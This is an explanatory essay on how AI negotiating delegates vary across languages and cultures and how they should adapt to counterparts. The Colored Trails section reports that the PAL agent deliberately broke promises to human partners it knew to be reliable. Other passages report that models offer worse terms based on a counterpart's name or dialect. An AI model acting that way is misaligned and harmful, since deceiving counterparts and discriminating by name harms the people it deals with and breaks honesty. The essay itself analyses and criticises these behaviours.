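Buyers without instructions most closely resemble a delegate whose principal has not specified a negotiating style. With Gemini, language also made the greatest difference for these buyers, at 49 points. Cooperative buyers nearly always reached a deal in either language.

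In English, buyers without instructions reached agreement even less often than headstrong buyers, who were allowed to give way if they would otherwise lose the deal. When the seller was in no hurry, 32 of the 36 negotiations with uninstructed buyers broke down. In 28 of these, the buyer treated its target price as an absolute limit and walked away, typically within eight turns. The purchasing manager in Chicago who gives his delegate no instructions may think he has left it free to use its judgment, but it will abandon a supplier over a few cents.

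The difference between the languages arose during the bargaining. The dollar figures here assume a buyer with a target of $100 and a seller with a target of $200. Buyers' first offers differed by only about $2 between the languages. By the end, sellers bargaining in Korean had come down by $35 more than sellers bargaining in English, and buyers bargaining in Korean had raised their offers by $9 less. The average agreed price was about $126 in Korean and $151 in English, but this comparison is unreliable because it leaves out failed negotiations, and only two of the 12 advertisements produced agreements under every combination of conditions. The concession figures include failed negotiations, so they don't have this problem.

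Qwen also labelled the messages in the Gemini negotiations using Brown and Levinson's categories of politeness. Face-threatening acts were about equally common in both languages. Sellers softened 11.7% of them in Korean and 3.6% in English, while buyers softened 51.6% in Korean and 44.9% in English. Even in Korean, sellers made most of their refusals and counter-offers quite plainly. Hints accounted for at most 0.2% of face-threatening acts in either language, so Gemini almost never refused indirectly, even in Korean.

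The sellers who softened their wording also gave more money away, so the experiment doesn't show that politeness produced the agreements. People also didn't systematically check Qwen's labels. Sellers could have done either without the other, so a firm that wants a more courteous delegate should check whether it also makes larger concessions.

The result was weaker with Qwen as the negotiator. Agreement was 13.9 points higher in Korean, with an interval from 0.0 to 28.7, and in 12 of the runs meant to be in Korean the models wrote in English. Sellers again conceded more in Korean. But the difference was about the same for all three kinds of buyer, so the particular sensitivity of buyers without instructions may be specific to Gemini.

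These results describe only how two models behave when they write Korean, and they are not evidence about Koreans. No Korean took part in the bargaining, and the advertisements were translations of American ones with the American places and dollar prices left in. Eom and Khandwekar warn against using the results to stereotype human negotiators.

The translation also makes it harder to say what caused the difference. The researchers translated the instructions too, and the Korean for "headstrong" may sound milder than the English. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also large when neither side had such instructions, with agreement in 11% of English runs and 50% of Korean ones. But the prompts in those runs still stated a target price, and the Korean phrase for it may sound more like a hope and the English one more like a limit. The buyer and seller always shared a language,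 so it's also impossible to tell which side's Korean mattered. Pairing an English-speaking buyer with a Korean-speaking seller, and the reverse, would help to answer that.

### Indian and European languages

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games between pairs of older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. They found no general tendency for models to become more accommodating outside English, which a developer could have corrected for.

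In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The acceptance rate was 93.1% in English and lower in all three Indian languages, with the lowest rate, 84.4%, in Gujarati. The difference for Hindi could be due to chance. The first player also offered less in Punjabi, an average of 38 units out of 100 compared with 43 in English. The effect on agreement is the opposite of what Eom and Khandwekar found for Korean.

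A buying and selling game, which is closer to the classified advertisements, ended in agreement at least 97% of the time in every language. Prices also differed little. Of the 20 units between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, sellers captured 7.1 in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages, and these differences were not statistically significant. The choice of model had a much larger effect. In the English games, GPT-4o captured between 19 and 20 units as a seller, while GPT-3.5 captured less than one.

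In the last game, players exchanged two kinds of resources. They traded about 16 units on average in English and nearly 19 in each Indian language, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as richer exploration of possible deals. But the two players' payoffs add up to 60 in every language, so the extra trading produced no joint gains.

This study helps with the problem of translated instructions. Its main prompts were in English and told the models to bargain in, say, Punjabi. When the researchers repeated the Ultimatum Game with two other English wordings, and then with the instruction written in the bargaining language, the main differences remained. The language of the conversation itself therefore seems to matter, at least in that game and for those models.

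Among European languages, the differences can be small. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2026) had models play three negotiation games in English, German and Italian, with and without explicit reasoning before each reply. Reasoning made much more difference than language. It raised GPT-5's average score by 31.4 points out of 100, at several times the cost. With reasoning, GPT-5 scored 95 in English, 94 in German and 88 in Italian.

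These scores measure how good the final deals were, so two delegates with different manners could get the same score. Sinha and colleagues did not let their models reason step by step, so we can't say whether the differences they found would persist in delegates that reason before writing, as most current ones do.

Hakimov and colleagues also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, almost always reasoned in English, even when negotiating in German or Italian. A leading commercial model mostly reasoned in the language of the negotiation. A company in Munich that wanted to know why its AI negotiator had refused an offer might therefore find the reasoning in English, even though the refusal was emailed in German. Reasoning in English might also bring English habits into the negotiation, but that would need a separate test.

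### Whether one document gives one default

A model with one written default can still negotiate differently in different languages. The evidence for this is stronger for style than for the terms of the deal. Both the email drafts and the taarof study show that models write differently depending on the language of the prompt. On terms, Gemini's results changed a great deal between English and Korean, Qwen's changed less clearly, and the older models in the Indian study agreed on almost the same prices in every language. Still, a firm can't assume that a delegate it tested in English will bargain the same way in Korean.

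None of these experiments measured honesty by language, so they do not show whether a model that refuses to invent a competing price quote in English also refuses in Korean or Gujarati. This matters more than how often the model apologises. A developer that relies on one document to keep its models honest should first check whether they behave the same way across languages.

The firm in Chicago can avoid some of the variation by giving more precise instructions. "Get the lowest price" and "the target is $9" leave the delegate to guess how firm the figure is, and the guess may depend on the language. An instruction such as "Aim for $9, accept anything up to $10, and ask me before you break off the talks" leaves much less to guess. Many English-language buyers walked away because they treated a target as a limit, which suggests that such instructions would help, though no one has yet shown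 that they remove the difference between languages.

The firm can also run its own test before the delegate writes to a real supplier. It would have the delegate negotiate the valve purchase against another model in English, Japanese and Korean, using the same figures, and compare how often they agree, at what price, and with how many false statements. If the true agreement rates matched Gemini's, the firm would need about 55 runs in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they matched Qwen's, it would need nearly 200. The runs should also vary the products and prices, because repeating one negotiation 200 times mostly shows how the delegate handles that negotiation.

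A higher rate of agreement would not necessarily benefit the firm. A delegate that buys may be accepting offers too readily, and one that sells may be giving up too much profit. If the firm finds that suppliers in Busan get better terms than suppliers in Osaka only because the delegate writes to them in a different language, it will have to decide which terms it wants to offer.

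## Adapting to the counterpart's culture

A delegate that bargains differently in Korean and in English already treats suppliers differently, although nobody at the Chicago firm decided how. The firm could instead have it adapt deliberately. The delegate would use cues about the counterpart to guess what she expects, adjust its conduct to suit, and revise the guess after each reply.

Suppose the firm asks for quotations online, and the first reply comes from a webmail address and is signed "Naomi Tanaka". The delegate guesses from the name that she is Japanese and would like a courteous opening that doesn't mention price. It writes one and waits to see how she responds. But Naomi is a common name in both Japan and English-speaking countries, and many Brazilians have Japanese surnames, so she may be in Osaka, São Paulo or Chicago.

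### How models respond to cues

A language model can pick up hints about people's backgrounds from their names, their dialect, their earlier messages or a label in a customer record. If it represented each group consistently, its responses wouldn't depend much on which hint it received. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts and three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for healthcare, legal or salary advice, such as what starting salary a software engineer in Seattle should request. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a first name, earlier conversations or an explicit label. For Black users, some prompts instead used African American dialect.

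They measured how far each hint moved the answers from those the models gave without a hint, then correlated the changes. The changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of hint was the same, but the changes for a single group correlated at only 0.66 when the kind of hint differed. How the researchers signalled an identity therefore affected the answers more than the identity did. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six kinds of cue in seven models and found closer agreement between cues overall, but still enough variation to change conclusions about bias.

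So a delegate that sees only Naomi Tanaka's signature might treat her differently once somebody enters "Japanese" in her record. Both studies examined how models respond to the person they are helping, not to a counterpart, and Tonneau and colleagues covered only the United States. The effect could be larger or smaller in a negotiation between countries.

### From a name to an expectation

In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 900 names from 30 cultures and found that models make strong assumptions about a user's culture when a prompt mentions the user's name. A model can therefore assign people to the wrong culture, or flatten differences by treating a name shared across several countries as if it belonged to one of them.

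A correct guess about the country would still leave much uncertain, because people within a country differ. In the earlier invented survey, 69% of Japanese managers and 31% of American managers wanted a long preliminary discussion. Suppose that 80% of the people called Naomi Tanaka who might answer the firm's request are Japanese managers and the rest are American ones. The chance that this one wants a long discussion is

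0.80 × 0.69 + 0.20 × 0.31 = 0.61.

The delegate has made two uncertain inferences, from name to country and from country to person, and the result is only somewhat better than a coin toss.

The model may also be wrong about what people in a country want. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared several early GPT models' answers to survey questions about cultural values with those of real people. When the prompt named no culture, the models' answers tended to resemble those of people in Western countries. Naming the country usually improved the match, but for 19% to 29% of countries and territories it didn't help or made the match worse. Newer models may do better, and survey answers may not predict how a model would treat a supplier.

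Most research on culture and negotiation covers how people bargain with their compatriots, as Imai and Gelfand point out. Even accurate knowledge of a culture may therefore not describe how its members bargain with people from other cultures.

### From a guess to an offer

A delegate that understands its counterpart correctly must still use that knowledge well, and current models are poor at this. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told AI negotiators what the other side valued. The agents accounted for this accurately and early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably improve their results. They often offered the other side something it wanted without securing something they wanted in return. The researchers then required the agents to state, before each offer, what they would concede and what they wanted for it. Individual messages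 looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

A delegate might therefore learn that Naomi Tanaka values early payment and agree to it without asking for anything in return. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found something similar in agents based on GPT-4o, which earned about as much as people did but tended to offer concessions that the other side would accept. A delegate that also believes it should be especially accommodating to people from some countries may get worse terms when negotiating with them.

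A delegate that guesses at a counterpart's culture can also give that counterpart worse terms. Suppose two American companies each quote $12 for the same valve, and the delegate decides from the owner's name that one of them is used to hard haggling. It opens at $8 with that company and at $9 with the other. If each negotiation ends halfway between the offer and the quote, the delegate's firm pays that company $10.00 per valve and the other $10.50. On an order of 10,000 valves, the company receives $5,000 less because of its owner's name. This could also be illegal, since the US Civil Rights Act of 1866 gives people of every race the same right to make contracts.

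The evidence that models do this is mixed. *What's in a Name?* (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models of the time for advice, including what to offer for a used bicycle or car. The models suggested much lower opening offers to sellers with names common among Black Americans than to sellers with names common among White Americans. The gap nearly disappeared when the prompt included a figure to start from, so the models seem to have relied on the name when they had no better information.

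In the newer tests by Tonneau and colleagues, using names to signal whether a user was Black or White made little or no difference on average. Dialect and explicit labels made a difference more often. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues suggested that the model favoured Black users and others suggested the opposite. An audit that only swaps names could therefore miss a difference that appears when a supplier writes in dialect.

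Research on other groups leaves large gaps. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) examined negotiation advice from four models and used 80,000 queries in its second study alone, but it varied the candidate's gender and used typically White names. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a small Llama model scored between 64% and 66% on computer science questions whether it had an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White persona. But a firm can't infer from similar scores on a knowledge test whether the model would offer suppliers from these four groups the same price.

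The safest rule for the Chicago firm is to let a guess about culture change the wording and pace of a message, but not the opening price, the limit or the size of a concession. Naomi Tanaka's own offers may affect all of these, because they are evidence about her company. The firm should also give the delegate an opening figure, and test the delegate by sending it the same quotation under different names, in different dialects and with different labels in the customer record. If the prices differ by more than chance would explain, the delegate is letting these cues affect the price, which the firm didn't intend.

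### Two agents that learned from their partners

Before capable language models existed, researchers built two agents that updated their model of a partner during a negotiation, and tested them with people in several countries. Both agents played Colored Trails, a board game in which each player starts with 24 coloured chips and tries to reach a goal eight steps away. Each step uses up a chip of the right colour. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, each leftover chip earns 5, and a player who falls short loses 10 points for every remaining square.

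Players often lack chips in the colours they need, so they propose trades. After agreeing on a trade, both simultaneously decide how many of the promised chips to hand over, and nothing forces them to keep their word. In some games both players need chips from each other, and in the rest only one does.

Gal, Kraus and colleagues (2011), in *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures*, gave their agent no data about any country and did not tell it where its partner was. It kept track of two traits. Helpfulness was the share of the partner's proposals that offered the agent more chips than they asked for. Reliability was

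r = chips delivered / chips promised.

The agent updated both figures as the game went on. It chose between offers by weighing its own expected score against its partner's, giving the partner's score more weight the more cooperative the partner had been. It always kept its first promise because it had no experience of the partner yet. After that, it sent everything it had promised if r was above two-thirds and nothing if r was below one-third. If r was in between, its decision depended on which player still needed the other's chips.

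The researchers tested the agent on 209 students in the United States and Lebanon. Averaged over both countries, it did about as well as the students (165 points to 162), but it beat the Americans and lost to the Lebanese.

Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012), in *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, started with a model of each population instead. They trained neural networks on nearly 400 earlier games from the United States, Lebanon and Israel, to predict whether a person would accept an offer and how much of a promise that person would keep. The new agent, PAL, used these predictions to look two rounds ahead and choose the action with the highest expected score. It also revised its view of the individual after each round:

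new reliability = 0.7 × old reliability + 0.3 × latest reliability.

An estimate of 0.70 fell to 0.49 if the partner then delivered nothing, and rose to 0.64 if the partner delivered everything in the following round. PAL could therefore respond to a broken promise without giving up on the partner.

Haim and colleagues tested PAL on 157 students who had not contributed to the training data. It outscored people in all three countries.

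| Agent and country | Agent's score | People's score | Promises kept by agent | Promises kept by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gal and colleagues, Lebanon | 159 | 180 | 98% | 92% |
| Gal and colleagues, USA | 170 | 146 | 62% | 65% |
| Haim and colleagues, Lebanon | 133 | 95 | 39% | 69% |
| Haim and colleagues, USA | 193 | 76 | 19% | 60% |
| Haim and colleagues, Israel | 153 | 98 | 38% | 50% |

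(The last two columns give the share of the promised benefit, in points, that each side delivered.)

The first agent lost in Lebanon because it judged reliability too coarsely. Someone who promised ten chips and delivered seven counted as highly reliable, and the agent gave that person everything it had promised in return. When people in Lebanon needed the agent's chips but it didn't need theirs, they delivered 87% of what they promised, while the agent delivered 99%. The agent also made more generous offers to people it considered reliable. In Lebanon, its proposals were worth 149 points to the person and 143 to itself, while people's proposals were worth 154 to themselves and 123 to the agent.

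A delegate that relied on first impressions would have made a different mistake. The Americans' opening proposals would have given the agent 138 points on average, compared with 99 from the Lebanese participants, but the Americans then delivered much less of what they promised. A single label such as "cooperative" would hide the difference between making generous offers and keeping promises.

PAL won largely by breaking its promises, so its results are less encouraging than they look for anyone who wants a trustworthy delegate. In one game in Lebanon, it agreed to a trade that would give it the chips it needed to finish. It had learned that people there were reliable, and it exploited this by sending nothing. The person sent the chips anyway. A delegate that kept the fixed minimum could not do this, and nobody has shown that it would still win.

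An agent can also outscore its partner without earning a high score itself. In Lebanon, PAL earned 133 points and the person 95, whereas the older agent earned 159 and the person 180. A firm that cared about its own score, and not about beating its supplier, would therefore have preferred the older agent, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments involved different students and slightly different rules.

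PAL's results in the United States also show how wrong a first guess about a country can be. In the earlier games, Americans who did not need their partner's chips had a reliability of only 10%. In the new games, Americans in the same position reached 69%, perhaps partly because PAL was more reliable when it depended on them. PAL started these games by delivering about 38% of what it promised and averaged 48% over the whole game, so it adjusted in the right direction, but only a little.

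In both experiments, the researchers told the students that their partners were human. In the research by Karpus and colleagues, Americans were much less willing to repay an AI's trust than a human's, so the students might have broken more promises to an agent that identified itself as an AI. Gal and colleagues also paid every student a fixed sum regardless of score.

No study since 2025 appears to have repeated this test with a language model and human counterparts in several countries. Eom and Khandwekar came closest, but their English and Korean negotiations were between copies of one model. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a language-model negotiator that adjusts its offers to its opponent, but its simulations were all in English and it leaves cultural adaptation to later research. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), models represent different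 cultures and negotiate guidelines with each other, not with people. A claim that a current delegate adapts well to foreign suppliers therefore still needs evidence from such a test, preferably with a delegate that keeps its promises and discloses that it is an AI.

### How much adaptation people like

A delegate that had identified a culture correctly would still need to know how much to adapt to it. In *When in Rome?*, Francis (1991) asked Americans to judge Japanese businesspeople who adapted to American behaviour not at all, moderately or substantially. The Americans found the moderate adapters the most likeable. This pattern didn't reappear when Francis repeated the experiment with Korean businesspeople, so the first result doesn't establish that heavy adaptation looks insincere.

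Pornpitakpan (1999) tested the opposite direction in *The Effects of Cultural Adaptation on Business Relationships*, with Americans selling to 145 Thai and 101 Japanese professionals. Thais liked the Americans better the more they adapted. Among the Japanese, liking rose up to moderate adaptation and then levelled off. Heavy adaptation did harm in only one of the four comparisons, so the usual warning against adapting too much has weaker support than its popularity suggests.

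For the sales manager in Osaka, these results support moderate adaptation, since going further would probably gain nothing. The delegate could address her formally and thank her for the quotation, but it doesn't need to open with a remark about the season, as a traditional Japanese business letter does. A delegate that wrote exactly like an employee of a Japanese company might also mislead her about who she was negotiating with.

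Adapting bargaining strategy is riskier than adapting manners. *Strategic Adaptation in Intercultural Negotiation* (Ramirez-Marin, Brett and colleagues, 2015) compared Spanish pairs, American pairs and mixed pairs. American pairs relied on sharing information and treated the negotiation as a problem to solve, while Spanish pairs relied on emotional arguments and treated it as a contest. In mixed pairs, negotiators adapted strongly to each other's tactics. The Spanish negotiators did better than their American counterparts, but joint gains were lower than in American pairs, and the Spanish earned less than Americans who negotiated with each other.

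The valve example shows how both can be true. If Chicago and Osaka find the 140-point agreement, each gets 70. If they fight over 100 points and Osaka wins 60, Osaka beats Chicago but gets 10 points fewer than it would have under the 140-point agreement.

The mixed pairs negotiated in Spanish, which may have favoured the Spanish side, so adaptation did not necessarily cause the loss. The direction of any adjustment is also hard to predict. *Concessions across Cultures* (Ramirez Marin and Barragan Diaz, 2019) reports three further experiments in which honor norms and emotions changed how dealing with a foreigner affected concessions. A delegate has good reason to match a counterpart's formality, but not their competitiveness. It can keep making multi-issue offers to someone who argues.

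### When both sides adapt

The counterpart may be adapting too. *Negotiating with “Romans”*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a meeting in Paris where an American followed a Frenchman's lead and spoke French. After ten minutes the American hesitated over the word *opérations*, and the Frenchman at once asked in fluent English whether he would like to switch. They could resolve the matter in a sentence because they were in the same room, but people who prepare separately can't.

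In 2009 Wendi Adair, Masako Taylor and Catherine Tinsley published a survey of Americans who had negotiated with Japanese businesspeople and Japanese who had negotiated with Americans. According to *Culture in Negotiation*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, participants typically adjusted too far towards the other side's culture. They expected their counterparts to negotiate as they would at home and did not allow for the fact that their counterparts were adjusting too. For example, an American might communicate indirectly with a Japanese manager who had prepared to speak directly.

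A simple game shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose Chicago and Osaka must each decide, before hearing from the other, whether to keep their own style or adopt the other side's. If both use the same style, the side it belongs to gets a payoff of 2, because that side is comfortable and the other understands it. The other side gets 1. If their styles differ, both get 0. In each cell below, Chicago's payoff comes first.

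| | Osaka keeps its style | Osaka adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago keeps its style | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Chicago adapts | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

There are two stable arrangements in which one side always keeps its style and the other always adapts. Each side prefers the one in which it keeps its own, and nothing in the game determines which they choose. If neither side has more reason than the other to give way, the remaining possibility is that each sometimes keeps its style and sometimes adapts.

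Let q be the probability that Osaka keeps its style. Chicago gets 2 × (1 − q) on average by keeping its own, since that works only if Osaka adapts. It gets q by adapting. If one of these were larger, Chicago would always do that, so it will vary its choice only if

2(1 − q) = q, that is, when q = 2/3.

The same reasoning applies to Osaka, so each side keeps its own style two-thirds of the time. Both keep their own style with probability 4/9, both adapt with probability 1/9, and they match in the remaining 4/9 of cases. Half of those matches are on Chicago's style and half on Osaka's, which gives each side an average of

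2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3.

Even the less favoured side in a match gets 1, so both would do better if one of them agreed to give way every time.

The game also explains the over-adjustment in the survey. Adapting is the better choice for a negotiator who thinks the other side is more than 2/3 likely to keep its own style. Negotiators who expect foreigners to behave as they do at home put that probability close to 1. If both sides reason this way, both adapt and both get nothing.

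Experience doesn't necessarily correct this mismatch. Suppose both firms read the transcript after each order and rewrite their delegates' instructions for the next. If both adapted, each sees that the other used an unexpected style and goes back to its own. The next order is then also a mismatch, so each concludes that it should have adapted, and both adapt again.

People don't always adapt too much. In the simulation by Adair and her colleagues, the Japanese adapted but the Americans did not. The survey relied on professionals' memories of real negotiations, so they may have adapted less than they believed. The low joint gains in the simulation also show a limit of the game, because a shared style makes a conversation easier to follow but doesn't ensure that anyone finds the best trade.

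### A stated rule for two delegates

Two AI delegates may be worse at this game than two people. If Chicago and Osaka both use the same model with similar instructions, the two copies are likely to reason the same way and make the same choice. Their styles will not match if both adapt or if neither does, so they need something that distinguishes one from the other so that only one adapts.

A convention can supply it. For example, the two companies could agree that the buyer's style applies. Chicago then gets 2 and Osaka gets 1, and both do better than the 2/3 each could expect without a rule. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone, because the mismatch would leave it with nothing. If the companies want to share the advantage, they can use the buyer's style for one order and the seller's for the next, which gives each an average of 1.5 per order.

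The delegates also have to say what the style is. Otherwise Osaka's delegate would know to adapt to Chicago but would have to guess how people there write, relying on stereotypes again. The opening message could include a line such as "We suggest short messages with the terms first. For the next order, we'll follow your preference." The delegates could then avoid guessing each other's manners from names and countries.

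Letting whoever writes first choose the style would also work, but it would reward haste. Letting the side that cares more decide would give each delegate a reason to exaggerate how much its side cared, though it sounds fairer, especially if a director in Osaka will read every message and nobody in Chicago will. Taking turns is easier to check. The rule should cover only manners, because a company has no right to lie even if it calls lying a matter of style.

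When the counterpart is a person, the firm doesn't need to take turns adapting. The delegate can change its style with almost no effort, while the sales manager in Osaka has to work at writing like an American. She may still do so out of courtesy unless she knows that the delegate will adapt to her, so it can tell her in its first message, "Please write in whatever way is easiest for you, and we'll follow."

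## One default, several defaults or a question to the principal

An offer to follow the sales manager's style is useful only once she has written something. The delegate has to write the first message in some style, and if the manager in Chicago never mentioned style, his instructions have a gap. No contract covers everything, so lawyers have long relied on default rules, which are terms that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. If a firm in Illinois orders valves from one in Ohio and neither says where the seller must deliver them, American sales law makes it the seller's place of business. A delegate can use the same kinds of rule, though it has to fill gaps before a dispute begins rather than afterwards, as courts do.

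### Default rules in contract law

Under the most influential theory, lawmakers should choose as the default the term that most parties would have picked if they had thought about it. Only the minority then has to spend time agreeing on something else. A developer who followed this theory would find out how most principals want a first message to read and train the delegate to write that way.

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a different kind of rule, the penalty default. This is a term that the better-informed party won't like, which gives that party a reason to speak up. One of their examples is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers, and the mill stood idle. The English court refused to award the mill's owners their lost profits, because the carrier could not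 have foreseen them. Customers who would lose a lot from a delay therefore have a reason to warn the carrier, who can then charge more or take more care. A delegate would be using a penalty default if it refused to discuss price until the manager in Chicago had stated the firm's limit.

Porat and Strahilevitz review the objections to this idea in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014). People may keep quiet anyway, since a mill owner who reveals how much he stands to lose gives the carrier a reason to raise its price. The legal scholar Eric Posner adds that any default makes the people who dislike it speak up, so lawmakers may as well choose the one that the fewest people dislike.

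These objections are weaker between a manager and his own delegate, because he gains little by hiding his priorities from an agent that bargains for him, unless he fears that it will leak them. But a penalty default makes no sense for manners. The delegate would have to write badly on purpose until somebody complained, and the sales manager in Osaka would suffer because the manager in Chicago had failed to give the delegate information.

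Porat and Strahilevitz want the law to fit defaults to the person. For example, a shop might by default deliver a large television to a customer who uses a wheelchair, while other customers have to collect theirs. They call a rule crude if it relies on one visible trait, such as sex or age, and granular if it combines many facts about a person's circumstances and past behaviour. To find out what people want, they would give a small group plenty of time and information to choose their own terms. Everyone else would get the terms chosen by the group members they most resemble.

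"Write formally to Japan" is a crude rule. A granular rule would depend on how this supplier has written, how quickly she replies and what she has asked for before. But a firm doesn't have that data about a new supplier, with whom the delegate most needs a default.

### What a wrong default costs

A majority vote is a poor way to choose a default if mistakes in one direction do more harm than mistakes in the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the people who hear from a delegate expect direct dealing, with terms in the first message, and 40% expect relational dealing, which starts with thanks and introductions. A relational party treated directly loses 10 units of goodwill and business, while a direct party treated relationally loses 3, mostly in time. A party treated as it expects loses nothing.

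The average damage is then 0.40 × 10 = 4.0 for a direct default and 0.60 × 3 = 1.8 for a relational one. Most people would have voted for the direct default, but it does more than twice as much damage. The relational default does less damage as long as more than 3/13 of people, or about 23%, expect it. The ranking also depends on how much damage each mismatch does. If an unwanted introduction did 7 instead of 3 to a direct party, the relational default would average 4.2, slightly worse than the direct default.

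The delegate could instead guess what each person expects. If it guesses correctly with probability q in both groups, the average cost is

(1 − q) × (4.0 + 1.8) = 5.8(1 − q).

This is less than 1.8 only if q is above about 69%. People may also resent a wrong guess more than a standard letter, because it shows that somebody has sorted them into a type. If that resentment adds 2 to the loss from each wrong guess, the expected loss rises to 7.8(1 − q), and guessing is better only if q is above about 77%.

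In the invented survey of American and Japanese managers, a delegate that relied on country alone was right about 69% of people. At that accuracy it would do no better than the relational default, and if wrong guesses offended people it would do worse, at 2.4 against the default's 1.8.

A delegate doesn't have to guess about everyone, though. It can keep to the relational default and drop it only for people who give good evidence that they want something else. If s is the probability that a particular person wants direct dealing, being direct costs 10(1 − s) and being relational costs 3s, so being direct is better when

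s > 10/13, or about 0.77.

(It is a coincidence that this matches the last threshold.)

For the blunt engineer in Osaka, s was 31% before he wrote, 73% after one blunt message and 94% after two. The delegate should therefore stay courteous after his first message and be direct after his second. For an American sender, s starts at 69%, which is also too low for the delegate to be direct, and reaches 93% after one blunt message. With these costs, the sender's country doesn't change the opening message, but it affects how soon the delegate can drop the formalities.

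### When a question is worth asking

Asking is best when its expected loss is smaller than that of every alternative. With the numbers above, the loss from asking has to be below 1.8, or below 5.8(1 − q) if the delegate guesses well enough to beat the default. If the delegate guesses correctly 90% of the time, the limit is 0.58.

A firm can spread the cost of a question over several orders. A question that costs 6 in a manager's time is too expensive for a single order, but if the answer serves for ten, it costs 0.6 per order. The answer may also be wrong, because the manager in Chicago knows how he wants his firm to sound but may not know what his counterpart in Osaka expects. If he is right 80% of the time, the misfit cost is still 5.8 × 0.20 = 1.16 after he has answered, so the question is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.64.

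The sales manager is better placed to answer, and the delegate could ask her, "Shall we send our terms now, or would you like to hear about the firm first?" But someone who expects to build a relationship before discussing terms may find the question abrupt, or reply "whichever suits you" out of politeness. Asking it at the end of a courteous first message can make it less awkward.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed "active choice", in which people must pick a term because the contract can't be silent about it. A developer could apply this by having the delegate show the principal two versions of the opening message and wait until he picks one. That would take him a few seconds and be easier than answering an abstract question about his preferred style, but doing it for every message would be tiresome.

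### How much control principals want

Some principals want to answer such questions themselves, and others use a delegate so that they won't have to. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine of 45 situations in which an AI agent might act for them. In their written answers, people often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. Those who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, and those who feared that automation would make the activity less fulfilling wanted less.

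This suggests letting the delegate write messages on its own but having it ask before it commits the firm. However, the participants all lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may want to be asked about different decisions.

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each participant read about one imagined AI system, such as one that manages a home or helps a team work together. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the system did and to feel connected to it. They also chose between paired descriptions, such as an AI with "little autonomy" and one with "autonomy".

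| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preferred an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |

Ge and colleagues explain this by how people see their relationship to their surroundings. People who see themselves as separate from their surroundings and acting on them will want AI to stay in the background and obey, while those who see the influence as mutual may accept an AI that takes the initiative.

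Of the three measures, the groups differed least in how much control they wanted. Cultural group accounted for about 5% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 17% for connection and 33% for a combined score of nine choices like the one about autonomy. The Chinese participants still wanted control, with an average rating well above the middle of the scale. The Chinese group was younger, had more men and ranked higher on income, but the differences remained after the researchers allowed for this. Ge and colleagues devised the measures themselves, and they warn that nobody knows whether the answers predict how people treat a real system.

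A much larger survey found big differences between countries in a related attitude, people's willingness to accept AI in various roles. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 2023 data from 30,994 people in 35 countries, who were asked whether they would accept an AI as a companion for daily tasks, an adviser on a minor mental health problem, a teacher for their child or a doctor. People were most willing to accept the companion and least willing to accept the doctor. Willingness differed by nearly 30 percentage points between countries, even after the researchers adjusted for personal factors such as loneliness, optimism and trust in online information. PsyPost's *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* reports that 62.5% of participants from sub-Saharan Africa accepted an AI companion for daily tasks, compared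 with 32.9% of those from Nordic countries.

Neither survey asked about negotiation, and someone who wouldn't let an AI diagnose an illness might still let it buy gaskets. Attitudes can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies which suggests that people in Japan and Korea see robots less favourably than people in several Western countries do. Yet in the games Karpus and colleagues ran, Japanese participants exploited a cooperative AI less than Americans did.

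It is simpler to ask each principal once how often he wants the delegate to consult him than to set this by country. A developer who used these averages to make a delegate in Shanghai ask fewer questions than one in Chicago would again be guessing a person's preference from his country's average. Until the principal answers, the delegate should ask him before doing anything the firm can't easily undo, such as accepting an offer or breaking off the talks. An unnecessary question takes a minute of his time, whereas an unwanted contract for 10,000 valves could cost thousands of dollars.

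### When the principal wants speed and the counterpart wants courtesy

The calculation of misfit costs included only the recipient's expectations, but the principal has expectations too. Suppose the manager in Chicago wants a quick deal, and the sales manager in Osaka expects a few days of preliminary exchange. His firm loses 4 from the delay if the delegate agrees to the exchange, and her company loses 10 if it doesn't (again, invented numbers). Agreeing makes the combined loss smaller, but the delegate works only for the Chicago firm, which would bear that loss.

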